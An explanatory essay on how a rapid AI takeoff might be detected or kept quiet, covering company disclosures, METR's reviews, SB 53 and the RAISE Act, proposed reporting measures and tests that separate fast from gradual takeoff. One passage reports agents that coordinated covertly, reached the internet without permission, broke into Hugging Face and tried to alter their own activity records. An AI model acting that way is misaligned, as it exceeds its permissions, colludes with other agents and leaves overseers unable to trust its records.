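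Outsiders could learn much more from employees than from any of these measurements, if they believed what the employees said. But AI companies have promised so much that the public might dismiss an employee's post announcing an intelligence explosion as marketing. Dated benchmark scores or records of an AI running its own research would be more convincing, though an employee would probably have to break a contract to publish them.

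Employees may not know how much AI is speeding up research either. After METR published its assessment, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much". McCandlish is responsible for the company's safety policy on scaling and presumably sees more of the evidence than most of its staff. A whistleblower who reported that research felt ten times as fast could be wrong by a factor of three.

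Accidents can reveal internal systems that a company had no plans to discuss. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Chan and colleagues, OpenAI had given roughly 1,200 internal agents separate tests to complete in isolation, but the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and tried to alter the records of what they had done. Outsiders learned a lot about those agents, but an accident shows only what an AI can do at one moment, not how fast it is improving. Better containment would make such accidents rarer regardless of the pace of research, and more capable agents might succeed in altering the records.

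### Reasons to keep a takeoff quiet

In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) argue that companies will have growing reasons to cut back on public releases. AI that can do research automates a company's scarcest and most valuable labour, and the leading company can use it to extend its lead. Selling it would give rivals the same advantage. Stix and colleagues expect companies to use a growing number of their best systems only internally, perhaps for as long as those systems are in service.

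Many researchers expect developers to keep some advanced AI internal, though how many depends on how one counts. The abstract of Field and colleagues' interview study reports that 17 of 25 participants expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve AI with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. The results section counts only the 20 participants who clearly addressed whether companies would release models able to do AI research. Half of these expected companies to keep the models internal, 20% expected public release, and the rest gave mixed answers. The abstract's figure covers a looser claim, because a company could reserve more of its systems and still release some. The interviewees also generally meant systems withheld from the public, not necessarily from the government.

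Their most common reason was competition, which came up in 12 interviews. Ten mentioned the shortage of compute, and six mentioned security or the risk that others would copy the AI's abilities. Governments might add to the secrecy, because a country that saw the technology as a military advantage would want to hide its progress from its enemies.

Automation could also make secrets easier to keep. Thousands of human researchers talk to friends and change jobs, whereas a company can monitor everything an AI researcher writes, erase its memory and give each copy only the information it needs. A small group of senior staff could then direct the research while most of the company worked on products and knew little about it. But the agents in the Hugging Face incident ignored the separation that OpenAI had set up, so companies can't yet rely on these controls.

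### Reasons it might come out anyway

Ten of Field and colleagues' interviewees cited financial pressure, the most common reason given for expecting public release. A startup founder thought people overrate the chances of secrecy, because AI companies need to raise another $20 billion every year and investors want to see growing revenue. Others mentioned leaks by insiders and the companies' habit of boasting about what their AI can do.

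Seven interviewees expected governments to step in, and one company researcher predicted that the FBI would raid a company that kept such AI to itself. If Reed is right that AI needs practice on real problems outside the laboratory, then to keep improving its best models, a company would also have to let customers use them.

These are good arguments against a secret that lasts for years, but weaker against one that lasts three months, which could be long enough for a fast takeoff. A company that has just raised money can go a quarter without releasing anything impressive and keep selling last year's models. Its data centres would already be built. Leaks would probably begin within weeks, but other people would need time to decide whether to believe them.

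Rivals close behind are the other main obstacle to secrecy, because they may find the same methods or hire the people who did. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that openly available models trail the best closed ones by four months. But if the leader sped up to ten times the old pace while a rival four months behind did not, the gap would grow to 40 months of ordinary progress after another four months. Outsiders could then learn little about the leader's capabilities by looking at its rivals. They could learn more if automated research began at several companies at about the same time, which seems at least as likely.

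I think a rapid takeoff is unlikely to be completely secret, but outsiders would quite likely suspect it without being able to measure it. Roughly the same thing happened with the much smaller acceleration of 2026.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

No leading company tried to hide that AI was speeding up its research in 2026. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, included a section on unreleased models. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that the company had voluntarily revealed a lot, some of it alarming. OpenAI also published its internal figures voluntarily.

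The public couldn't get a precise answer about speed. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, but did not believe it was twice as fast as it would be without AI. Brinsa quotes the public wording as "not yet by a factor of 2".

METR read the private version. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in it was just below two, and the company thought the true figure was more likely lower than higher. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

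The public sentence matched Anthropic's central estimate, but it would also have been true if the factor had been 1.2. Someone testing takeoff forecasts could not have used it to tell a modest productivity gain from a near doubling.

The difference also matters because Anthropic's own safety policy sets a threshold at a twofold speedup. As Cotra summarises the policy, progress counts as dramatically accelerated when Anthropic observes or expects it to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In early November, in a filing required before selling shares to the public, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra reads METR's findings as showing that Anthropic had already met it.

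The filing supports the argument that companies disclose information when they need investors. It also shows the argument's limits, because the warning came about two and a half months after the August report and was vaguer than what METR published the same week.

Even prompt reporting has a lag. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) notes that the August report covered the period to 15 July. Outsiders learned that the private estimate was close to two when METR published on 5 November, 16 weeks after that period ended. In 16 weeks, a company makes about seven months of ordinary progress if it works at twice the old pace, and about three years if it works at ten times the old pace.

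### What METR could see but not repeat

METR got more access to Anthropic than it had expected, including forecasts for a future model. METR controlled its own methods and conclusions, although Anthropic could refuse individual requests. When METR published, it reported that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". According to Brinsa, METR did not endorse this reasoning and noted that readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

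Anthropic's reason has some merit. If METR had published a method that doubled the speed of research, it might have helped every other company accelerate, which few people worried about takeoff would want. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check. Evidence about what causes an acceleration is often also evidence about how to produce one, so the more clearly a finding would settle the dispute about takeoff, the stronger the commercial and safety reasons for withholding it may become.

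Earlier reviews had fewer redactions, but they also covered less. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Apart from the redactions METR noted, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) under terms that let Anthropic veto or redact anything, and Anthropic redacted nothing. But they describe their review as relatively lightweight and based only on the company's internal report. A company has less to redact when reviewers see less, so the number of redactions alone is a bad measure of openness.

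The terms have improved in at least one way. For the November assessment, METR had the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its own findings relied on the redacted material. METR also listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know that something is missing and roughly what it concerns. In its earlier pilot risk report, Anthropic (2025) had gone further in another respect by asking METR to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate.

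Outside review can also change what the public should believe without revealing secrets. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that its models posed very low catastrophic risk through automated research. METR, which had seen extra non-public material, concluded in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the company's report didn't adequately support this claim. Readers couldn't check everything behind that judgement, but they learned that an informed outsider was unconvinced.

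All of these arrangements depend on the company's consent, so it could end them when they matter most. Mowshowitz has therefore backed a proposal for Congress to subpoena Anthropic and read the full assessment.

The companies' voluntary figures are also hard to compare because each company chooses its own measure. Anthropic reports the share of research that AI completes with only general supervision, while OpenAI reports how many hours its agents run, so nobody can tell from these figures which company has automated more. Google said, as quoted by Chan and colleagues, that its staff use AI in almost all coding, technical design and research ideation, "to different degrees depending on the task". This statement would be equally true shortly before a takeoff and several years before one.

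### What the law requires

Much AI regulation takes effect when a company releases a product. Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 enacted and proposed laws in the United States and Europe, and found that in most of them the word "deploy" could be interpreted to cover more than public or commercial release. Later rules deal with internal use more directly, but none requires a company to report how much AI is speeding up its research.

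California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, defines deployment as making a model available to somebody else. A company must therefore publish a report when it releases a new frontier model, but not when its own staff start using one. Under separate provisions, large developers must explain how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use and send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of that risk, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. If AI progress became ten times faster, three months would contain as much progress as two and a half years at the old pace. The summaries cover catastrophic risk rather than the pace of progress, and the public doesn't see them.

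SB 53 also protects some whistleblowers, mainly employees whose job is to assess or manage serious safety risks, when they report a substantial danger or a breach of the law. An ordinary researcher who reported only that progress had become ten times as fast would probably not be protected.

New York's RAISE Act, which lawmakers amended to follow California's law more closely, is due to take effect in January 2027. It will require large developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, but a takeoff in which nothing visibly went wrong would not trigger a report. As of December 2026, Congress had passed no equivalent federal law.

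The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring companies to disclose how they use their models to develop other models. Before releasing one of the most capable models, a company that has signed the code must include this information in a report to the EU's AI Office. But the company only has to send the report if it plans to release the model in Europe. A model like Anthropic's Model 2, which the company doesn't plan to release, might never need a report, however much it contributed to its successors.

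The American laws have a further gap because they define a frontier model by the computing used to train it. Both SB 53 and the RAISE Act set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, and according to Kaplan, most of the Claude models released in 2026 fell below it. SB 53 also counts the computing used for later training, so the totals might differ. Still, a software takeoff would consist largely of getting more ability from the same computing, and the more it succeeded, the less this threshold would capture. The EU's threshold is ten times lower, which only postpones the problem.

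*Internal deployment gaps in AI regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026), which Chan and colleagues cite, describes three broader weaknesses in the American and European rules. The rules are unclear about which internal systems they cover. They rely on assessments made at particular moments, although companies keep changing their internal systems. Regulators also know much less than the companies do, so they may not realise there is something to ask about. Faster progress makes the second weakness worse, because assessments go out of date sooner.

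### Reports from inside

Chan and colleagues want companies to report a standard set of figures to governments and independent auditors. Some, such as how a company divides its research spending between people, experiments and running AI researchers, would help estimate how likely an intelligence explosion is. Others, including the share of research contributions that come from AI and the rate at which algorithms become more efficient, would help detect its start. Companies would also have to explain how they decide to use an AI more widely internally, how they oversee it, and what has gone wrong.

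Standard definitions would allow companies to be compared, and confidential reporting would weaken Anthropic's commercial objection to publishing METR's evidence. Stix and colleagues similarly propose that companies give selected government agencies documentation on a system before using it internally. They suggest that governments could offer access to energy and better security in return.

Confidential reports would let officials see a takeoff that others couldn't. Outside researchers still couldn't use the figures to test their theories, and the public would have to trust the government's summary, much as it now has to trust METR's. A regulator could reduce this problem by publishing industry totals or by releasing the figures after a delay, though even a few months would be a long time in a fast takeoff.

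A fixed reporting schedule might also be too slow for the regulator itself. If progress were ten times as fast as before, even a monthly report would cover what used to be ten months of progress. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest that governments also consider requiring independent tests before a company uses a new AI internally, or placing auditors inside the company. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already stations inspectors at power plants, where they can check whether a reactor is running without waiting for the operator's next report.

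## Observations that would tell the views apart

An inspector inside an AI company could see a takeoff before the public could, but would still need to know what to look for. Some observations would separate the two views much better than others. Rising scores, growing productivity and research at twice its old pace are consistent with both.

Suppose that someone thinks fast and gradual takeoffs equally likely, and then learns that progress at a leading company has risen from two to three times its old pace. All the probabilities in this example are invented. If this observation has a probability of 0.5 under the fast view and 0.4 under the gradual view, belief in a fast takeoff moves from 0.50 to

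0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.4) ≈ 0.56

Now suppose instead that a company takes its researchers off one line of work, and that progress there keeps speeding up for a year without them. If this has a probability of 0.6 under the fast view and 0.1 under the gradual view, the result is

0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.1) ≈ 0.86

A failure would be informative too. If progress didn't keep speeding up without the researchers, belief in a fast takeoff would fall to 0.31.

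These figures hold only if the company reports the result correctly. Suppose it always reports a real speed-up, but also claims a speed-up in 30% of the cases where there was none, perhaps because it chose a flattering measure. The probability of such a report is 0.72 under the fast view and 0.37 under the gradual view, so belief in the fast view rises only to 0.66. This is less than half the shift that accurate reporting would produce, so it matters a lot how easily a company could game a measure.

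### Seven candidates

In this table, a gradual takeoff is one that lasts years because generations stay long, extra researchers stop helping or progress needs new chips.

| Observation | Fast takeoff | Gradual takeoff | Who could measure it | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Progress on a fixed stock of chips** | Each doubling of software quality takes less time than the last. | Doublings take as long as before, or longer. | The company, or an auditor with its compute records | Hints before the post-automation period, a clear result only during it |
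| **Automation and acceleration across companies** | Companies that automate more speed up more, above all near 100%. | Speed-ups level off as automation rises. | An auditor or regulator with comparable figures | Before, but only at high levels of automation |
| **Generation time** | It falls to weeks or days, and each generation still brings a large gain. | It stays at months, or short generations bring small gains. | The company | Before |
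| **Small experiments as a guide to large ones** | Small tests reliably pick the methods that work at full size. | Only tests near full size do. | The few companies that train frontier models | Before |
| **Human researchers leave a line of work** | Progress continues, then speeds up. | Progress stalls once the easy gains are gone. | The company, ideally with outside observers | Before, one line of work at a time |
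| **Work without checkable answers** | AI soon improves here too. | AI lags for years. | Anyone with access to the models and expert judges | Partly before, but decisive only during |
| **Time per improvement once AI passes the best researchers** | It shrinks to weeks, then days. | It stays at months, or grows. | The company first, others later | Only during, perhaps too late to act on |

Some results in the fast column would also fit Christiano's version of the gradual view, if the acceleration was moderate.

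### Taking people off the research

The most informative test a company could run before the post-automation period is probably to hand a whole line of research to AI. This would be a small version of Cotra's test of how much progress would slow if a company fired all its technical staff. The company could pick ten similar projects, such as different ways of making models cheaper to run, give each the same number of chips, and leave five, chosen at random, to AI alone.

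*Measuring AI R&D Automation*, by Chan, Padarath and colleagues, proposes that companies compare teams of people, teams of AI agents and mixed teams on the same research tasks. If the mixed teams do best, people still add something. Chan and colleagues warn that the result depends on how skilled the people are and which tasks the organisers choose, since long, vague problems favour mixed teams. A set task also tests less than a whole line of research, where the AI would have to keep deciding what to try next for months.

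The test would have to run for months. In the NanoGPT contest, AI agents soon ran out of the kinds of improvement they could find, so a burst of progress in the first month would fit both views. The gradual view predicts that after six months, most of the AI-only projects will have stalled and will need somebody to bring a new idea. The AI could also borrow ideas from human teams elsewhere in the company, so the company would need to record where each successful idea came from.

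Even if people are removed from the research, they should still oversee it. Kaplan writes that companies must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, given how uncertain they are about alignment. People could watch the AI and stop it without suggesting anything. But a reviewer who rejects bad results also steers the research to some extent, so the company should count how often reviewers step in.

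If the AI-only projects stalled, that would be strong evidence against a takeoff in the next few months, but weaker evidence against the fast view, which is about what happens once AI is better than the best researchers.

### Shorter generations

Ord's proposal that companies report their generation times would help here, because nobody can work them out from doubling times alone. If each generation takes six months and is four times as good as the last, software quality doubles every three months. The doubling time would fall to a month and a half if generations shortened to three months, or if they still took six months but each was 16 times as good as the last. Only shorter generations would make a takeoff of a few weeks much easier to believe, because a six-month generation can't fit into a few weeks.

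Ord suggests reporting separate figures for pre-training, which builds a model from a large body of text, and for the reinforcement learning that follows. If reinforcement learning took a week and pre-training still took three months, the evidence would be ambiguous until outsiders knew whether the weekly gains were running out. If both fell to a few weeks and the gains stayed as large as before, that would be hard to reconcile with a takeoff lasting many years.

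A company could make its generation time look shorter by calling every small update a new generation. To prevent this, generation time should be measured from when a model begins doing research to when a successor it helped build takes over the research. Public release dates wouldn't work as a measure, since a company can release models more often without building them any faster.

### The same chips for a year

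A company could test for a software feedback loop by fixing its stock of chips and checking whether progress still accelerates. Suppose AI does all the research and the first doubling of software quality takes 4.5 months. In the standard model with β = 1, software is eight times as good after ten months if r is 1.5, but only four times as good if r is 0.7. The company could probably measure that twofold difference.

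The result is harder to interpret while people still do part of the work, because AI's share might rise during the test and cause a speed-up that would end once AI did everything. The test would be better run in a line of research that AI already does alone.

The company would also have to prevent the research from using extra chips labeled for other work. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, discuss the same problem for rules that would limit how much computing companies use to improve AI. They want a definition that still works when companies rename their activities to get around it, and would rather include some harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI. A fixed-chips test needs a similar rule, because otherwise a company could generate training data on chips assigned to a product and report that its research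 computing hadn't changed.

Companies can more easily find out in advance whether small experiments predict the results of large ones. Before each big training run, a company could record a forecast based on its small experiments and later compare it with the result. Accurate forecasts of pre-training loss, which measures how well a raw model predicts text, wouldn't be enough. Kaplan notes that this loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training, but it doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows.

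Companies mostly scale up methods that did well in small tests, so they seldom learn whether those tests rejected methods that would have worked at full size. A fair check of the tests would also run some of the rejected methods at that size. This would be expensive, and even if the small tests proved reliable, that would remove only one obstacle to a fast takeoff.

### Comparing companies

The acceleration that Epoch AI dated to April 2024 roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models. Comparing companies would help to isolate the effect of automation, because a change that reaches every company at once can't explain why one speeds up more than another.

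By Amdahl's law, the comparison is most informative at high levels of automation. At 80% automation, a company works 5.0 times as fast if AI does its share of the work 1,000 times as fast as people, and 3.6 times as fast if AI does it only 10 times as fast. Other differences between companies could easily hide that gap. At 95% automation, the figures are 19.6 and 6.9.

METR's factors of 1.9 for Anthropic and 1.4 for all developers don't yet show whether companies that automate more progress faster, because the gap may come from the benchmarks and the companies don't publish comparable figures for automation. There are also only a few leading companies to compare. Those with the most chips may both automate more and progress faster, and all of the companies learn from one another.

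The choice of dates can greatly change the measured acceleration. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that Anthropic's progress up to Mythos Preview had accelerated by a factor of 1.86 if the trend bends at the release of Claude Opus 4.5, or 4.28 if it bends at the next model, Opus 4.6. For a comparison to be useful, researchers would need to fix the dates and the index before anyone saw the scores.

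### Work that nobody can score

Outsiders can test public models on work without checkable answers. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes a trial, published on 17 November 2026, in which Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models attempted real tasks from Epoch's work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, although the group included the top two models on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

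Ord points out that much recent progress has relied on reinforcement learning with answers that a program can check, and that performance may level off on tasks without such a check. If it does, even unlimited gains in efficiency might not produce an AI that surpasses people at everything. On the fast view, automated researchers would find a way around this limit within months.

Failures now don't favour either view much, because AI hasn't yet automated its own research. If AI still failed at such work a year after automating its research, a fast takeoff to general superhuman ability would clearly not have happened. If AI succeeded before automating its research, that would weaken Reed's argument about missing practice, but it would mainly suggest that full automation was close.

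Companies could also train their models to please the judges. To guard against this, testers should use new tasks each time and check months later whether anybody found the work useful.

### The fourteen proposed measures

Most of these tests need records that only the companies have. Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose fourteen measures for them to keep. Four are mainly about control: how often safeguards catch an AI that has instructions to sabotage research, how AI behaves in tests for misconduct, how many defects its work contains, and how often it tries to subvert real research. The remaining ten bear more directly on takeoff:

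| What the measure records | How it could mislead |
|---|---|
| AI's scores on research tasks | The tasks may have leaked into training data, and the best systems soon pass nearly all of them. |
| Results of human, AI and mixed teams | The choice of people and tasks can decide the winner. |
| Computing needed to reach a fixed score | Larger training runs can look like better algorithms. |
| Staff reports of AI use and time saved | People misjudge their speed, and stop counting tasks that are no longer theirs. |
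| AI's part in major decisions | Staff may play it down to protect their reputations. |
| How researchers spend their time | Time also shifts when a company changes its priorities. |
| Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Hiring also depends on funding and the job market. |
| How the company divides its computing | Companies sort their work into different categories. |
| Computing as a share of research spending | It also rises when chips get dearer or training runs get bigger. |
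| What AI may do without human approval | Official rules may differ from practice, and approval may be a formality. |

The number of researchers is especially easy to misread because it may not fall as AI takes over. People become more valuable while they are still needed for the last few tasks, so a company could keep hiring until shortly before it needed no researchers at all.

The same problem affects the measures as a group. Chan, Padarath and colleagues warn that the measures might hardly change when AI takes over the last human task, such as setting the overall direction, even if progress then speeds up enormously.

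They recommend reading the measures together. If AI agents used a growing share of a company's computing, for example, the cause might be a popular product. Automation would be the better explanation if all the growth came from agents working for the company itself and researchers were also spending most of their time directing AI. Outside checks would still be necessary, because a company might understate its automation to avoid government intervention.

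None of the fourteen measures records generation time. This is a serious omission for anyone who wants to predict takeoff speed, though the proposal's main purpose is to track automation and its effects on oversight.

Anthropic has begun to publish figures of this kind. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of the research AI does, how well people oversee the company's agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic also plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. It expects the figures to change if companies agree to slow down, so a fall in AI's share of the research wouldn't necessarily mean AI had reached a limit.

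### What would count against each view

A long plateau just above human level, after a company had passed Cotra's test, would refute the fast view only if nobody had deliberately slowed the work. Before full automation, the strongest evidence against the fast view would be generations that still took three months or more and brought no larger gains, even though AI did nearly all the work. It would also count against the fast view if small experiments proved unreliable.

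The version of the gradual view in which takeoff lasts years would be wrong if AI went from matching the best people to far surpassing them within a few months. Early evidence against it would be new generations of AI that arrived every week or two and kept bringing large gains on the same chips. Christiano's claim about continuity needs a separate test, because a takeoff can be both short and smooth. A huge leap between one system and the next inside the company developing them would be evidence against his claim.

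Some outcomes would be close to what both sides predicted. If takeoff lasted fifteen months, people who had predicted "months" and people who had predicted "years" could both say they were nearly right. Both sides should therefore write down beforehand how long they expect takeoff to last, in numbers, and the date from which they will count.

### Evidence that arrives too late

The clearest observation would be how long each further improvement takes after AI passes the best researchers. This would answer Alexander's question about whether the second breakthrough takes longer than the first.

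Even this requires a way to identify improvements of equal size. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability has units that always represent the same amount of improvement, as degrees Celsius do for temperature. The best substitute is probably to count how many times the computing needed to reach a fixed score has halved. But Chan, Padarath and colleagues point out that a score of 50% can take less computing to reach every year while the best achievable score stays at 75%, so an observer would also have to track problems that no system had yet solved.

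Suppose, with invented numbers, that takeoff consists of ten equal improvements and the first takes 60 days. An observer wants to see four improvements before trusting the trend.

| Each improvement takes | Time to see the first four | Time left for the other six |
|---|---|---|
| 10% longer than the last | 278 days | 678 days |
| As long as the last | 240 days | 360 days |
| 20% less time than the last | 177 days | 91 days |
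| 40% less time than the last | 131 days | 19 days |

When takeoff is faster, less of it remains by the time the observer is sure. Outsiders learned of Anthropic's private estimate of its own speed-up 16 weeks after the period it covered. A 16-week delay would use up all the remaining time in either of the last two rows.

Governments and companies that want to influence a fast takeoff can't wait for the clearest observation. They will have to act on weaker signs, and will sometimes be wrong. Chan, Winter and colleagues argue that an intelligence explosion would outpace normal policymaking, so governments should prepare their responses in advance and put them into effect as evidence comes in.

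The two observations in the first example show the trade-off. A government that acted only if progress kept speeding up without human researchers would miss 40% of fast takeoffs and raise a false alarm in 10% of gradual ones. If it also acted when a company's progress reached three times the old pace, and the two observations were independent, it would miss 20% of fast takeoffs but raise a false alarm in 46% of gradual ones. A modest response, such as sending in more inspectors, might be worth that many false alarms, while a long halt to research would need better evidence.

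Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed a similar arrangement for the companies. As Kaplan describes it, each company would promise not to cross common limits, based on pre-training loss and other measurements, until it could understand and monitor its AI well enough. Such limits take effect before anyone knows which view of takeoff is right. But if the limit were on loss alone, a company could stay within it and still make its models much more capable through reinforcement learning.
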